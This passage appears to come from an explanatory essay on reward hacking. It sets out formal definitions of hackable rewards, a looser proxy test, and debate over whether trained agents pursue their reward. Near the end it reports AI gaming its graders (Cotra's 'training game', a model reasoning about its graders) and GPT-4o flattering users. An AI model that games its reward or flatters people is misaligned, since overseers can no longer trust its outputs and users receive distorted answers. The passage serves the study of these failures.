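Even without manipulation, r̂ will differ from r*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising one reward could do harm under another. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no improvement under r̂ can lower the true reward.

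In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the true reward of the first set is at least as high. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Omitting details is safe here only if together they matter no more than any single detail that remains.

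This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but the true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates precisely: if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all the available policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards rates them all the same. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, so unless two rewards agree on every ranking, some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable rewards do exist, except in a degenerate case that the 2026 paper's correction excludes.

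The condition is very strict. Suppose r̂ scores the invented illness −0.9 instead of −1 and is right about the other two emails. Always sending the rude reply is worth 1 under both rewards. Sending the honest reply 66% of the time and the illness 34% of the time has a true value of 0.98 and a learned value of 1.01, so the rewards are hackable. But switching from the first policy to the second lowers the true value by only 0.02, and always sending the honest reply is still the best policy under r̂.

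Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to training a policy rather than specifications to optimise, though they accept that their strict definition weakens the point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with r* on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs only if training on it produces a policy with lower true reward than that base policy. The email with a small scoring error passes this test, while a fleet of cars that blocks a slip road fails if commuters end up worse off than with ordinary human drivers. The result depends on the choice of base policy, and passing means only that the trained policy is no worse than the base policy.

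### Whether the agent pursues its reward

All these arguments assume that an agent trained on r̂ will try to maximise r̂. Leike and colleagues count this as an advantage of a separate reward model, because anyone who understands the reward then knows what the agent is optimising for. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this inference in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the reward to adjust the network's weights so that some behaviours become more likely, but nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent the reward or seek it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to aim at tidiness, or at bins, without aiming at the reward.

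If so, an error in r̂ need not become a goal. Suppose r̂ overrates a reply that π0 gives once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 replies. There is about a 90% chance that the policy never produces that reply, in which case the algorithm cannot reinforce it. Likewise, even a perfect r̂ would not guarantee that the agent pursues r* in situations it never met in training.

The argument does not apply to every system. Best-of-N optimises the learned reward by construction, and AssistanceZero plans with predicted rewards during training. The argument is also less reassuring for models that can reason about how developers train them. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model would learn to "play the training game", working out what earns reward and doing it, because this strategy scores at least as well as honest effort and scores better wherever graders make mistakes. Some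 models now discuss their graders in their written reasoning, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra. Such reasoning shows that a model can represent the grading process, but not whether the model's goal is a high grade.

Even if Turner is right, reward errors that the policy encounters during training can still shape its behavior. GPT-4o flattered its users after training that rewarded replies they liked, and it could have learned to do so whether or not it sought thumbs-up ratings. A developer who finds that r̂ scores every sampled reply correctly still has to check how the policy behaves in situations that training did not cover.
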